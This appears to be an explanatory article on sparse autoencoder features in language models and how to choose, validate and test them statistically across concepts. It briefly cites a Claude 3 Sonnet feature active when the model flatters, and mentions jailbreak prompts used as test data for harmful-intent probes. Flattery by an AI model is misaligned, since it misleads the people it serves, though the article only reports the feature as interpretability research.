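# Sparse autoencoder features as concepts, and how to read statistical tests across concepts in one model

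## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and two ways of testing features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is called a feature, and the full set that one SAE learns is its dictionary. Many features are active on text that a person can describe in a few words, such as text in Arabic script or passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers therefore use features as stand-ins for concepts, where a concept is any category or property that a person can describe. They can ask which features go with a given concept, or whether something holds for concepts in general. They usually answer both questions with a statistical test, which is easy to run and easy to misread because one model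 supplies thousands of features.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that its layers revise in turn. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers. For each token, the model keeps 768 numbers in its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. These numbers form a vector, a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

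In language models, a single neuron (one unit of a layer, with one number as its output) often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer very little about the text from the fact that one is active.

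The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction and still represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a concept that is present also produces a small signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. This interference seldom does harm if most concepts are absent from most tokens.

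Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass five artificial properties of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the properties were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear which of these results carry over to real networks, but any network with more properties to represent than neurons is unable to give each property its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out.

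Behind all this stands the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it by an approximate equation:

x ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each w is the direction of one concept, and each s is that concept's strength in the text. The hypothesis seems to hold for some concepts but is doubtful for others. Engels and colleagues (reviewed by Shi and colleagues) found that several models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. However, a later paper built a similar circle from twelve correlated single directions.

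Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts stored at right angles, one on each of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron with four mutually exclusive inputs, each calling for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one input and about 0.7 if it fires on two. Training for next-token prediction can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

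### How an SAE works

An SAE estimates concept directions from the activations alone, without a predefined list of concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides an SAE into an encoder, a decoder and a loss.

The encoder takes the activation vector x for one token. For each feature it holds a list of weights as long as x. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant. If the total is positive, it becomes the feature's activation on that token. If it is negative, the activation is zero, a rule known as ReLU. For all features at once:

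f = ReLU(Wx + b)

The list f is much longer than x. The SAE that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used with GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 numbers in x. On any one token, nearly all of the feature activations should be zero.

The decoder rebuilds the original vector. Each feature has, besides its encoder weights, a direction d in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

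x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

A researcher can therefore measure a feature's activation on each token and its direction, which is the same for every token.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called an L1 penalty. Shu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the network could rebuild its input well but disentangle nothing. The researcher chooses α, and a higher value switches off more features but loses more information. No term in the loss refers to human concepts. Researchers have found that many features in trained SAEs can be described, but the method doesn't guarantee this for any particular feature.

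The penalty also favors smaller activations, so training shrinks activations even when the right features are already active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought the TopK rule to large SAEs as an alternative. TopK drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. An SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used *k* = 64. A feature's activation then depends on the other features' values, because even a fairly high value is set to zero if 64 others are higher. After training, the same study replaced TopK with a fixed threshold so that each feature could be computed separately.

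In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors. By the end of 2024, dictionaries had reached 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the Claude features were ever active. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. A larger dictionary may divide one concept among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. Shi and colleagues prefer to call an SAE's units "latents" because researchers still have to show, case by case, that a unit matches something the model itself represents.

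### A small example

Suppose an invented model represents each token with two numbers, and its SAE has three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse. Feature A, for place names, has direction (1, 0). Feature B, for cold weather, has direction (−0.5, 0.87), and feature C, for the past tense, has direction (−0.5, −0.87). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and all constants are zero. The example sentence is "Paris was cold".

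| Token | Activation vector | A: place name | B: cold weather | C: past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2.00, 0.00) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| was | (−0.50, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| cold | (−0.75, 1.30) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

For "cold", the encoder computes a dot product of −0.75 with direction A, about 1.5 with B and about −0.75 with C. ReLU removes the two negative values, which are interference, and keeps only B's. The decoder then multiplies B's direction, (−0.5, 0.87), by 1.5 and recovers the original vector. Three features fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is present at a time.

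Suppose "Arctic" replaces "cold". It is both a place name and a word for cold, and we assume the model stores both concepts at strength 1. The activation vector is the sum of directions A and B, (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 0.5 for each, half of the true strengths, and the decoder rebuilds a vector of half the right length. The squared error is 0.25, and with α = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.1. If all three concepts were present at equal strength, their directions would cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish that token from one with no concepts.

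Researchers who do statistics on texts usually first reduce the table to one number per feature and text, often the average or the maximum over tokens. The three features' average activations over "Paris was cold" are 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged over the last three tokens of each of 300 prompts, which gave them a table of 300 rows and 24,576 columns.

### Labels

In a real SAE, nobody knows beforehand that feature B stands for cold weather. The most common way to find a label, which Shu and colleagues call MaxAct, is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and summarise what they have in common. A person can write the summary, but with millions of features a language model usually does. Another method multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output vectors for the words in its vocabulary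 and lists the words that score highest.

A label obtained this way is a hypothesis about the feature, based on an unrepresentative sample, since the strongest activations are a small part of all activations. Bricken and colleagues tested one such hypothesis, the label "Arabic script". Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different feature fires. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with an independent score for Arabic script. The label is good by the standards of the field but still wrong for a fair number of tokens.

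Other labels are more clearly wrong. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which one person hands something to another, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The feature that differed most between the model's failures and successes, number 17,491, is labelled "cryptographic keys" on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, where the label has a quality score of 96 out of 100. The feature fired when the object handed over was "the keys", though none of the sentences concerned cryptography.

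People also easily find patterns in top-activating texts, even for random directions. In a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets that most activated single coordinates of the language model BERT. They found one in 82% of the sets that most activated random directions, and in 14% of randomly chosen sets. Both groups of directions were small (25 and 33), but the experiment strongly suggests that a person can confidently label a direction that has no particular meaning.

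A feature with an accurate label may still not be a concept in the philosophical sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a feature labelled "sycophancy" in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active when the model flatters, but a system can flatter without having a concept of flattery. The difference is harmless for much statistical work, but it matters when a study claims to be about concepts rather than labelled features.

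### The statistical terms

Feature 17,491 had an average activation of 10.28 on the 61 prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong and 0.18 on the 239 that it got right. A statistical test is a way to check whether a gap like that could come from chance in which prompts the generator produced. It starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption of "no effect" that the data may give evidence against. Here, the null hypothesis is that, across all prompts of this kind, the feature has the same average activation on failures as on successes.

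The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For feature 17,491, the p-value was below one in ten billion after correction for the number of features tested. Rejecting the null hypothesis does not explain the difference, however. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255, so a feature that responds to the word "keys" would correlate with failure whether or not it helped cause it.

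An effect size measures how strong a relation is, separately from how certain we are that it differs from zero. For two groups, a common choice is Cohen's *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi count anything beyond 0.8 as large, and feature 17,491 reached 2.93. For two quantities that vary together, the usual effect size is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation. The p-value depends on both the effect size and the number of observations, so with enough observations almost any departure from zero, however slight, will produce a small p-value.

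A confidence interval gives a range for the effect size instead of a decision on whether the effect is zero. The procedure for a 95% interval would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples. One way to compute the interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the result for each, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of those results. The interval shows how the result might vary with other prompts if we redraw prompts, or with other features if we redraw features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states alongside each table of results what it resampled, and reports its four language models separately because redrawing within one model cannot show how much models differ.

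### Two questions that look alike

A researcher can use a feature screen to find which of these 24,576 features track sentiment. They might take a thousand film reviews, half of them favourable, average each feature's activation over each review, and compare the favourable reviews with the unfavourable ones. The observations are reviews. Repeating the comparison for every feature gives 24,576 tests, each with its own null hypothesis and p-value, and the outcome is a list of features.

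An across-concept test can examine whether abstract concepts have weaker effects on the model's output than concrete ones. For each of several thousand concepts, the researcher picks a feature, changes its activation, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. People have rated the same concepts from abstract to concrete. The researcher then computes one correlation between the ratings and the measured effects across all the concepts.

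| | Feature screen | Across-concept test |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | a text | a concept, or the feature that stands for it |
| Number of tests | one per feature, here 24,576 | one |
| Null hypothesis | this feature has the same average activation on favourable and unfavourable reviews | concreteness and effect on output have no correlation |
| Outcome | a list of features | one effect size with one p-value |

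The screen and the across-concept test are easy to confuse because they may start from the same dictionary and can both be reported with a phrase such as "highly significant across thousands of features". "Thousands" is the number of tests in the screen but the sample size in the across-concept test.

If no feature tracked sentiment, a screen at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still be expected to return about 1,229 features, which is why such studies correct for the number of tests. An across-concept test avoids this problem because it produces a single p-value, but that p-value can be tiny even when the correlation is weak. Suppose that 10,000 concepts show a correlation of 0.05 between concreteness and effect on output. The standard formula gives a p-value of about 6 in 10 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.07, but concreteness accounts for only a quarter of one percent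 of the variation in effects. The same correlation over 100 concepts would have a p-value of about 0.6. The formula also assumes that the 10,000 concepts are independent, although the dictionary may have split some of them from one another, and every observation comes from one model. The small p-value is therefore evidence of a weak tendency among the features of a single dictionary, not near-certainty that language models in general treat abstract concepts differently.

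## Choosing the features that stand for a concept

In the across-concept test on abstract and concrete concepts, the researcher picked one feature for each of several thousand concepts. That step requires several choices, and researchers who make them differently may test different things under the same name. They first have to choose an SAE, which means choosing a layer of the model, a dictionary size and a level of sparsity. Then they have to choose a rule that maps each concept to one or more features.

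### Layer, dictionary size and sparsity

Researchers usually train an SAE on the activations of a single layer, so the choice of layer determines which dictionary of features is available. One approach is to find the layer where ordinary classifiers, without an SAE, detect concepts most accurately. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Classifiers using the last token's activations did best at layer 20, so they took their SAEs from that layer. Layer 20 was best on average across the tasks, but a particular concept may be easier to detect at another layer.

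The size of the dictionary affects whether it contains a feature for the concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 small SAEs that had 768 to 98,304 features. They compared features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and checked whether the smaller SAE reconstructed the activations better. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. The dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 with no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary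 had a similarity of only about 0.3.

A bigger dictionary isn't always better, though. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on two image models and matched the features to attributes that people had labeled in bird photographs. For two of the four types of SAE, the match was best at 512 features or fewer. For TopK SAEs, it improved up to 2,048. They then edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a solid belly to a striped one, and checked whether the matched features responded to the change. In large TopK dictionaries, this response was much weaker even though the match had improved. A large dictionary offers more candidate features, and some of them will match the labels without detecting the attribute itself.

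Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to their classifiers, but that the classifiers did better with a larger L0, the average number of features active on a token. Dictionary size could still matter for a match limited to three features, because it can't combine many features that each capture part of a concept, as a classifier that draws on up to 128 features can. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible as long as the researcher doesn't use the final test result to choose.

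### Searching labels and ranking by mean difference

The quickest way to match a concept to features is to search the feature labels for the concept's name. This needs no labelled texts and is often the only practical option for thousands of concepts. However, it finds only features whose labels contain that name, so a search for "sarcasm" would miss a feature labelled "mocking replies".

Labels can also be inexact, as "Arabic script" was. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for features that stand for the first letter of a token in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature's active tokens came close to matching the tokens that begin with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b"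 was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features favoured tokens with the letter in second place. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary (1 is perfect). Someone who read a few examples would probably accept the label "starts with b".

A researcher who has texts with and without the concept can rank the features by how differently they respond. Kantamneni and colleagues computed, for each feature *i*:

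Dᵢ = | average of fᵢ over texts with the concept − average of fᵢ over texts without it |

They kept the features with the largest values. The ranking doesn't depend on anyone's labels and takes one pass through the data, but it is biased towards features with large activations. Suppose one feature has an activation of 20 on a tenth of the texts with the concept, another has an activation of 1 on all of them, and both are inactive elsewhere. The differences in mean activation are 2 and 1, so the first feature ranks higher even though it misses 90% of the texts with the concept. The two groups of texts may also differ in something other than the concept. For example, most of GPT-2 small's failures contained the words "the keys". The top features may also all respond to the same texts, in which case using the first ten adds little to using only the first.

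### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. A sparse probe may use only *k* features. It gives each of them a weight *w*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here p is the estimated probability that the text contains the concept, and b is a constant. Kantamneni and colleagues took the *k* features with the largest mean differences, then fitted the weights with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. They used *k* = 16 for probes that a person could inspect and *k* = 128 for accuracy. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it.

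A sparse probe can capture how features work together, which a ranking can't. For example, it can give a negative weight to a feature that matters only as a correction to another. But the weights are harder to read as a definition of the concept, because each depends on which other features are in the probe. If two features are nearly duplicates, the fit can divide the weight between them in many ways.

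Sparse probes were also no better at detecting concepts than simpler methods. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues tried five standard methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the set, an SAE probe did best on 14 tasks, but average performance on new texts fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced, and ordinary logistic regression on the full activations did better when labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts. Someone who only needs to detect a concept therefore doesn't need an SAE. The comparison is still useful for studying features, because it measures how much of what the model represents about the concept is missing from the chosen *k* features.

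### Matching a coalition of features

Klotz and colleagues treat each feature as either on or off and look for a small group, which they call a coalition, that is on for the right examples. They count the coalition as on if at least one member is. Their scores combine two quantities. Precision is the share of the examples where the feature is on that really have the concept. Recall is the share of the examples with the concept where the feature is on. With P for precision and R for recall:

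F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A value of β below 1 gives more weight to precision.

In an invented set of 1,000 texts, 100 are about sport. Feature A responds to football, feature B to tennis, and feature C to competitions of any kind, including elections and quizzes. A and B are both active on five of the sport texts.

| | Texts where it is on | Of these, about sport | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
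|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: football | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B: tennis | 40 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C: competitions | 120 | 70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A or B | 85 | 75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

If we choose one feature by F₁, we get C, which is wrong on 50 texts. A and B together are much better, although each alone has a lower F₁ than C.

Trying every possible group would take far too long with thousands of features, so Klotz and colleagues build the coalition one feature at a time, a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. With β = 0.5, it runs as follows on the example:

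1. It scores every feature against the 100 sport texts. A gets 0.75 and C gets 0.60, so A comes first. Precision matters more at this stage because a later member can add texts that A missed but can't remove texts that A wrongly included.
2. It removes the 45 sport texts that A has covered, which leaves 55 as the new target.
3. It scores the features again. B is on for 30 of the 55. The five sport texts that B shares with A now count against B, which discourages redundant choices, but B still wins.
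4. It checks the whole coalition against the original 100 texts. F₁ has risen from 0.60 to 0.81, so B stays.
5. It tries C next. Suppose C adds 10 sport texts that A and B missed, along with its 50 errors. F₁ would fall to 0.69, so the procedure stops without C.

Klotz and colleagues allowed at most three features per coalition. Coalitions matched the human labels better than single features did for all four types of SAE, on both bird attributes and objects in everyday scenes, and β = 0.5 generally did best. Part of this advantage is automatic, because with β = 1 the procedure starts from the best single feature and adds another only if F₁ goes up. But coalitions still scored higher after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score that an untrained SAE reaches by the same procedure. They tested only image models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to language. The procedure also ignores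 how strongly a feature is active, so it can't separate two concepts when the same feature activates weakly for one and strongly for the other.

### How many features a concept needs

Joining features with "or" works well when the features are narrow, but broad features may need "and" instead. If one feature is on for all animals and another for everything that lives in water, neither picks out fish by itself, but requiring both to be on comes closer.

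Zhang and colleagues studied combinations of this second kind. A ReLU feature is on for every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary. If a concept lies at the edge of the data, one boundary may separate it from the other concepts. If other concepts surround it, the SAE needs several features, each supplying one boundary. On artificial two-dimensional data, a single ReLU feature reached an F₁ of 0.405 for a surrounded concept, and seven features together reached 0.887.

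Zhang and colleagues then tested 15 real concepts, ten classes of photograph and five star ratings of sentences from Yelp reviews, with SAEs trained on image and text embeddings. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several features. For tench, a fish, five features raised F₁ from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star reviews, three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. However, when the comparison included both ReLU and TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 concepts scored best with a single TopK feature. Competition among TopK features gives each one extra boundaries, so a single feature that looks like a simple detector may not be one.

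Reaching the best score for a concept also took more features when the SAE had more features active per input, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. Among ReLU SAEs with similar sparsity, it tended to take fewer features when the dictionary was larger. The number of features therefore depends on both the concept and the SAE, and researchers shouldn't use it as a measure of how complex the concept is.

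### Splitting, and whether features are basic units

Feature splitting is easy to see by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In the larger dictionary, the best single feature for base64 will usually have high precision but low recall, and joining several features with "or" will recover most of the texts it misses.

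Leask and colleagues found that features merge as well as split in larger dictionaries, so a larger dictionary does not necessarily get closer to the smallest meaningful parts. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although they contain no new information.

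To test whether real features are combinations like these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's feature directions. The first SAE, for GPT-2 small, had 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. In a check on 1,000 features, a language model read the descriptions of each feature's parts and picked the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

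The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Being able to write a direction as a sum also doesn't prove that the model treats Einstein as a sum. But the parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and Leask and colleagues could rebuild the directions almost as well from those features. This is good evidence that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning a list that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The features a researcher counts would be different in a dictionary of another size.

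### Absorption and hedging

In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some texts where it should be active, because a more specific feature represents the general property instead. Suppose a token has both a general property and a specific one, each with strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions would reconstruct the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore adds the general property's direction to the specific feature's direction and switches the general feature off on those tokens.

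The sign of absorption is that the general feature's misses cluster where another feature is active. Zhang and colleagues found that a feature for tokens beginning with "s" missed 682 such tokens, 306 of which activated a feature for the fragment "st". Across their SAEs, the rate of absorption correlated at 0.95 with the share of tokens that the general feature missed but another feature caught, and at only 0.15 with the share of tokens missed overall. Low recall alone is therefore a poor sign of absorption. Adding the absorbing features to the coalition would recover missed tokens but lower precision. The "st" feature was also active on "estanding", and about half of the tokens that activated absorbing features didn't begin with the relevant letter.

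Hedging, nearly the opposite problem, occurs when a dictionary is too small to give two correlated concepts a feature each, so one feature becomes a mixture of both. Suppose there is room for one feature, the main concept has direction (1, 0), and a second concept with direction (0, 1) appears in 20% of the texts that contain the main one and in no others. If the feature points along (1, 0), the SAE loses the second concept whenever it appears, and the average squared error is 0.20. If the feature points along (0.97, 0.23), the error falls to about 0.15. Training minimises the error, so it produces the mixture. If the two concepts appear together less often than chance would predict, the mixture contains a negative amount of the second.

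Precision and recall may not reveal hedging. In this example the feature is on for exactly the right texts, but its activation is higher when the second concept is also present. If the second concept sometimes appears alone, the feature is weakly active there too, and precision falls. Another sign of hedging is that the feature's direction shifts when the researcher adds more features to the dictionary, because the second concept then gets its own feature and is no longer mixed into the first. Enlarging the dictionary makes hedging less likely but absorption more likely, so no size reliably avoids both.

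### Concepts that form curves

The mappings so far assume that a concept is either present or absent. That doesn't suit concepts with a range of values, such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this circle in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, along with curves for years, ages, temperatures and colours. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) When they moved the model's activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of its answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

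Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found that none represented curves compactly. A circle lies in a plane, so a few features that span the plane would be enough to represent it if the same ones were active for every value. Instead, each feature covered a limited range of values and overlapped with others, and a good reconstruction needed many more features than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten.

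A researcher who looks for "the year feature" will therefore find one with low recall that responds to a strange selection of years. Plotting each candidate's activation against the value of the concept shows the problem at once, since the result is a row of separate bumps. The harder task is to find out which features belong together when nobody knows the concept in advance. Neighbouring pieces of a curve needn't have similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. They recorded each feature as s = 1 when active and s = −1 when inactive and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

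p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features *i* and *j* tend to be active together, after accounting for all the other features. A strongly negative Jᵢⱼ is also informative, because features for different days should exclude one another. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, this method and a simpler measure of joint activity grouped the features correctly, but similarity of directions did not. The test used only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

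### When one feature matches many concepts

A mapping can also give several concepts the same feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, wrote eight sentences with and eight without each of 83 concepts, from astronomy and law to beekeeping and glassblowing. For each concept, he subtracted GPT-2 small's average activation vector on the sentences without it from the average on the sentences with it. He then searched one published SAE for the feature whose direction was nearest to the result, v:

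best match = the feature *i* with the largest |cos(v, dᵢ)|

Four features were the nearest matches for 22 of the 83 concepts. Feature 14,149 was nearest for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Two others were nearest for five each, and the last for four. The same few features recurred in separate sets of 33 and 48 concepts.

Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few independent directions to keep distant concepts apart, but he leaves the cause open. The sentences may be part of the cause. When he added concepts whose sentences all followed one template, more of them shared a feature. Sixteen sentences also give only a rough estimate of a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and anything else the sentences have in common will affect that estimate. Most matches were poor. Only seven of the 83 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features was never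 active on the sentences about its concept. The search always returns the nearest feature, even if it isn't close, so a study that maps concepts this way should report how good the matches were and how many concepts share a feature.

### Sets of features change with the wording

Some researchers represent a concept by all the features active on its name instead of choosing among them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested how stable such sets are. They put a noun into a fixed sentence, such as "This is a shovel", and added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on the noun should mostly stay active. Across 200 nouns, typically 20% to 60% of those features switched off, and the share grew with each adjective.

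TopK SAEs have to lose features in this test, because a new feature can become active only if another becomes inactive. But Bolik and colleagues saw similar losses in other types of SAE, including one designed to reduce absorption, so absorption probably isn't the main cause. In the middle layers of the smallest model they tested, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, most of these had fallen to around the activation threshold and were not strongly suppressed. An on-or-off record therefore exaggerates the change, and this exaggeration also affects coalition matching.

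Bolik and colleagues also measured how similar two words are by the share of active features they have in common. Clusters based on this measure agreed with human categories such as "bird" no better than clusters based on the original activations. Within a category, the measure was almost unrelated to people's judgements of which members are typical. Half of the features chosen from the word "shovel" alone may be inactive when the word appears in a real sentence, so it is better to choose features using texts that vary the wording around the concept and resemble the texts of the later test.

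### What counts as one observation

The mapping between features and concepts determines what one row of the data is before an across-concept test is run. In the sport example, a study that treats each feature as an observation has separate rows for football and tennis, and a larger dictionary might add a row for every other game. Sport is a single row if the study instead treats each concept as an observation and uses coalitions. Similarly, the years of a century could be one row, a hundred rows, or as many rows as there are features covering the curve. These choices give different sample sizes, and so different p-values, for the same model.

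Shared features have the opposite effect. If a researcher used Bal's 83 nearest matches to test how strongly each concept influences the model's output, the data would have 83 rows but at most 65 different features. The researcher would change feature 14,149, measure the effect once, and enter the same number for eight concepts. A p-value formula that uses only the number of rows cannot account for this repetition.

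Changing a coalition of three features will often affect the output more than changing one feature. If abstract concepts tend to need more features than concrete ones, a correlation between concreteness and effect size could come entirely from the number of features assigned to each concept. A researcher can guard against this by fixing the rule for choosing features before measuring any effects, recording how many features each concept received, and checking whether the correlation holds among concepts with the same number.

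## Checking that the chosen features carry the concept

Any rule for matching features to concepts will return a feature, even for a concept that the SAE has missed, so researchers need evidence that each chosen feature carries its concept before they run a statistical test. The weakest check is whether the feature also responds to the concept in new texts. Comparing the results with those from partly random SAEs then shows how much of the response depends on what the SAE learned. Ablation, which removes a feature's contribution to the model's activations, and steering, which adds to it, are stronger checks because they test whether the feature affects the model's output.

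### Activation on new texts

The feature that scores best out of many will look better than it is. Suppose that 24,576 features have nothing to do with a concept, and that each has an even chance of being active on any sentence. A researcher labels 16 sentences, half of which contain the concept. About 51 of the features would match at least 14 of the labels by luck. On 16 new sentences, each of those 51 would match about eight labels. Researchers should therefore measure precision and recall on texts that they didn't use to choose the feature.

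New texts from the same source may share the quirks of the old ones, so a stricter check uses texts from a different source. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports such a check on probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, some with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safety training) that were absent from the training prompts. No single feature was enough to fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on prompts from other sources. An ordinary linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect on both kinds of new prompts.

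The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. The SAE may also have failed to learn the concept. Either way, a feature labelled "harmful requests" would be a poor stand-in for harmful intent. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had probably lost some of the relevant information.

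The same project produced some evidence in favour of SAEs. Using the sparse probes, the team quickly found that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before the main comparison. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time. They later gave SAE research a lower priority but still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained model behaviour. In that role a feature only has to suggest a hypothesis, which the researcher can then test by other means.

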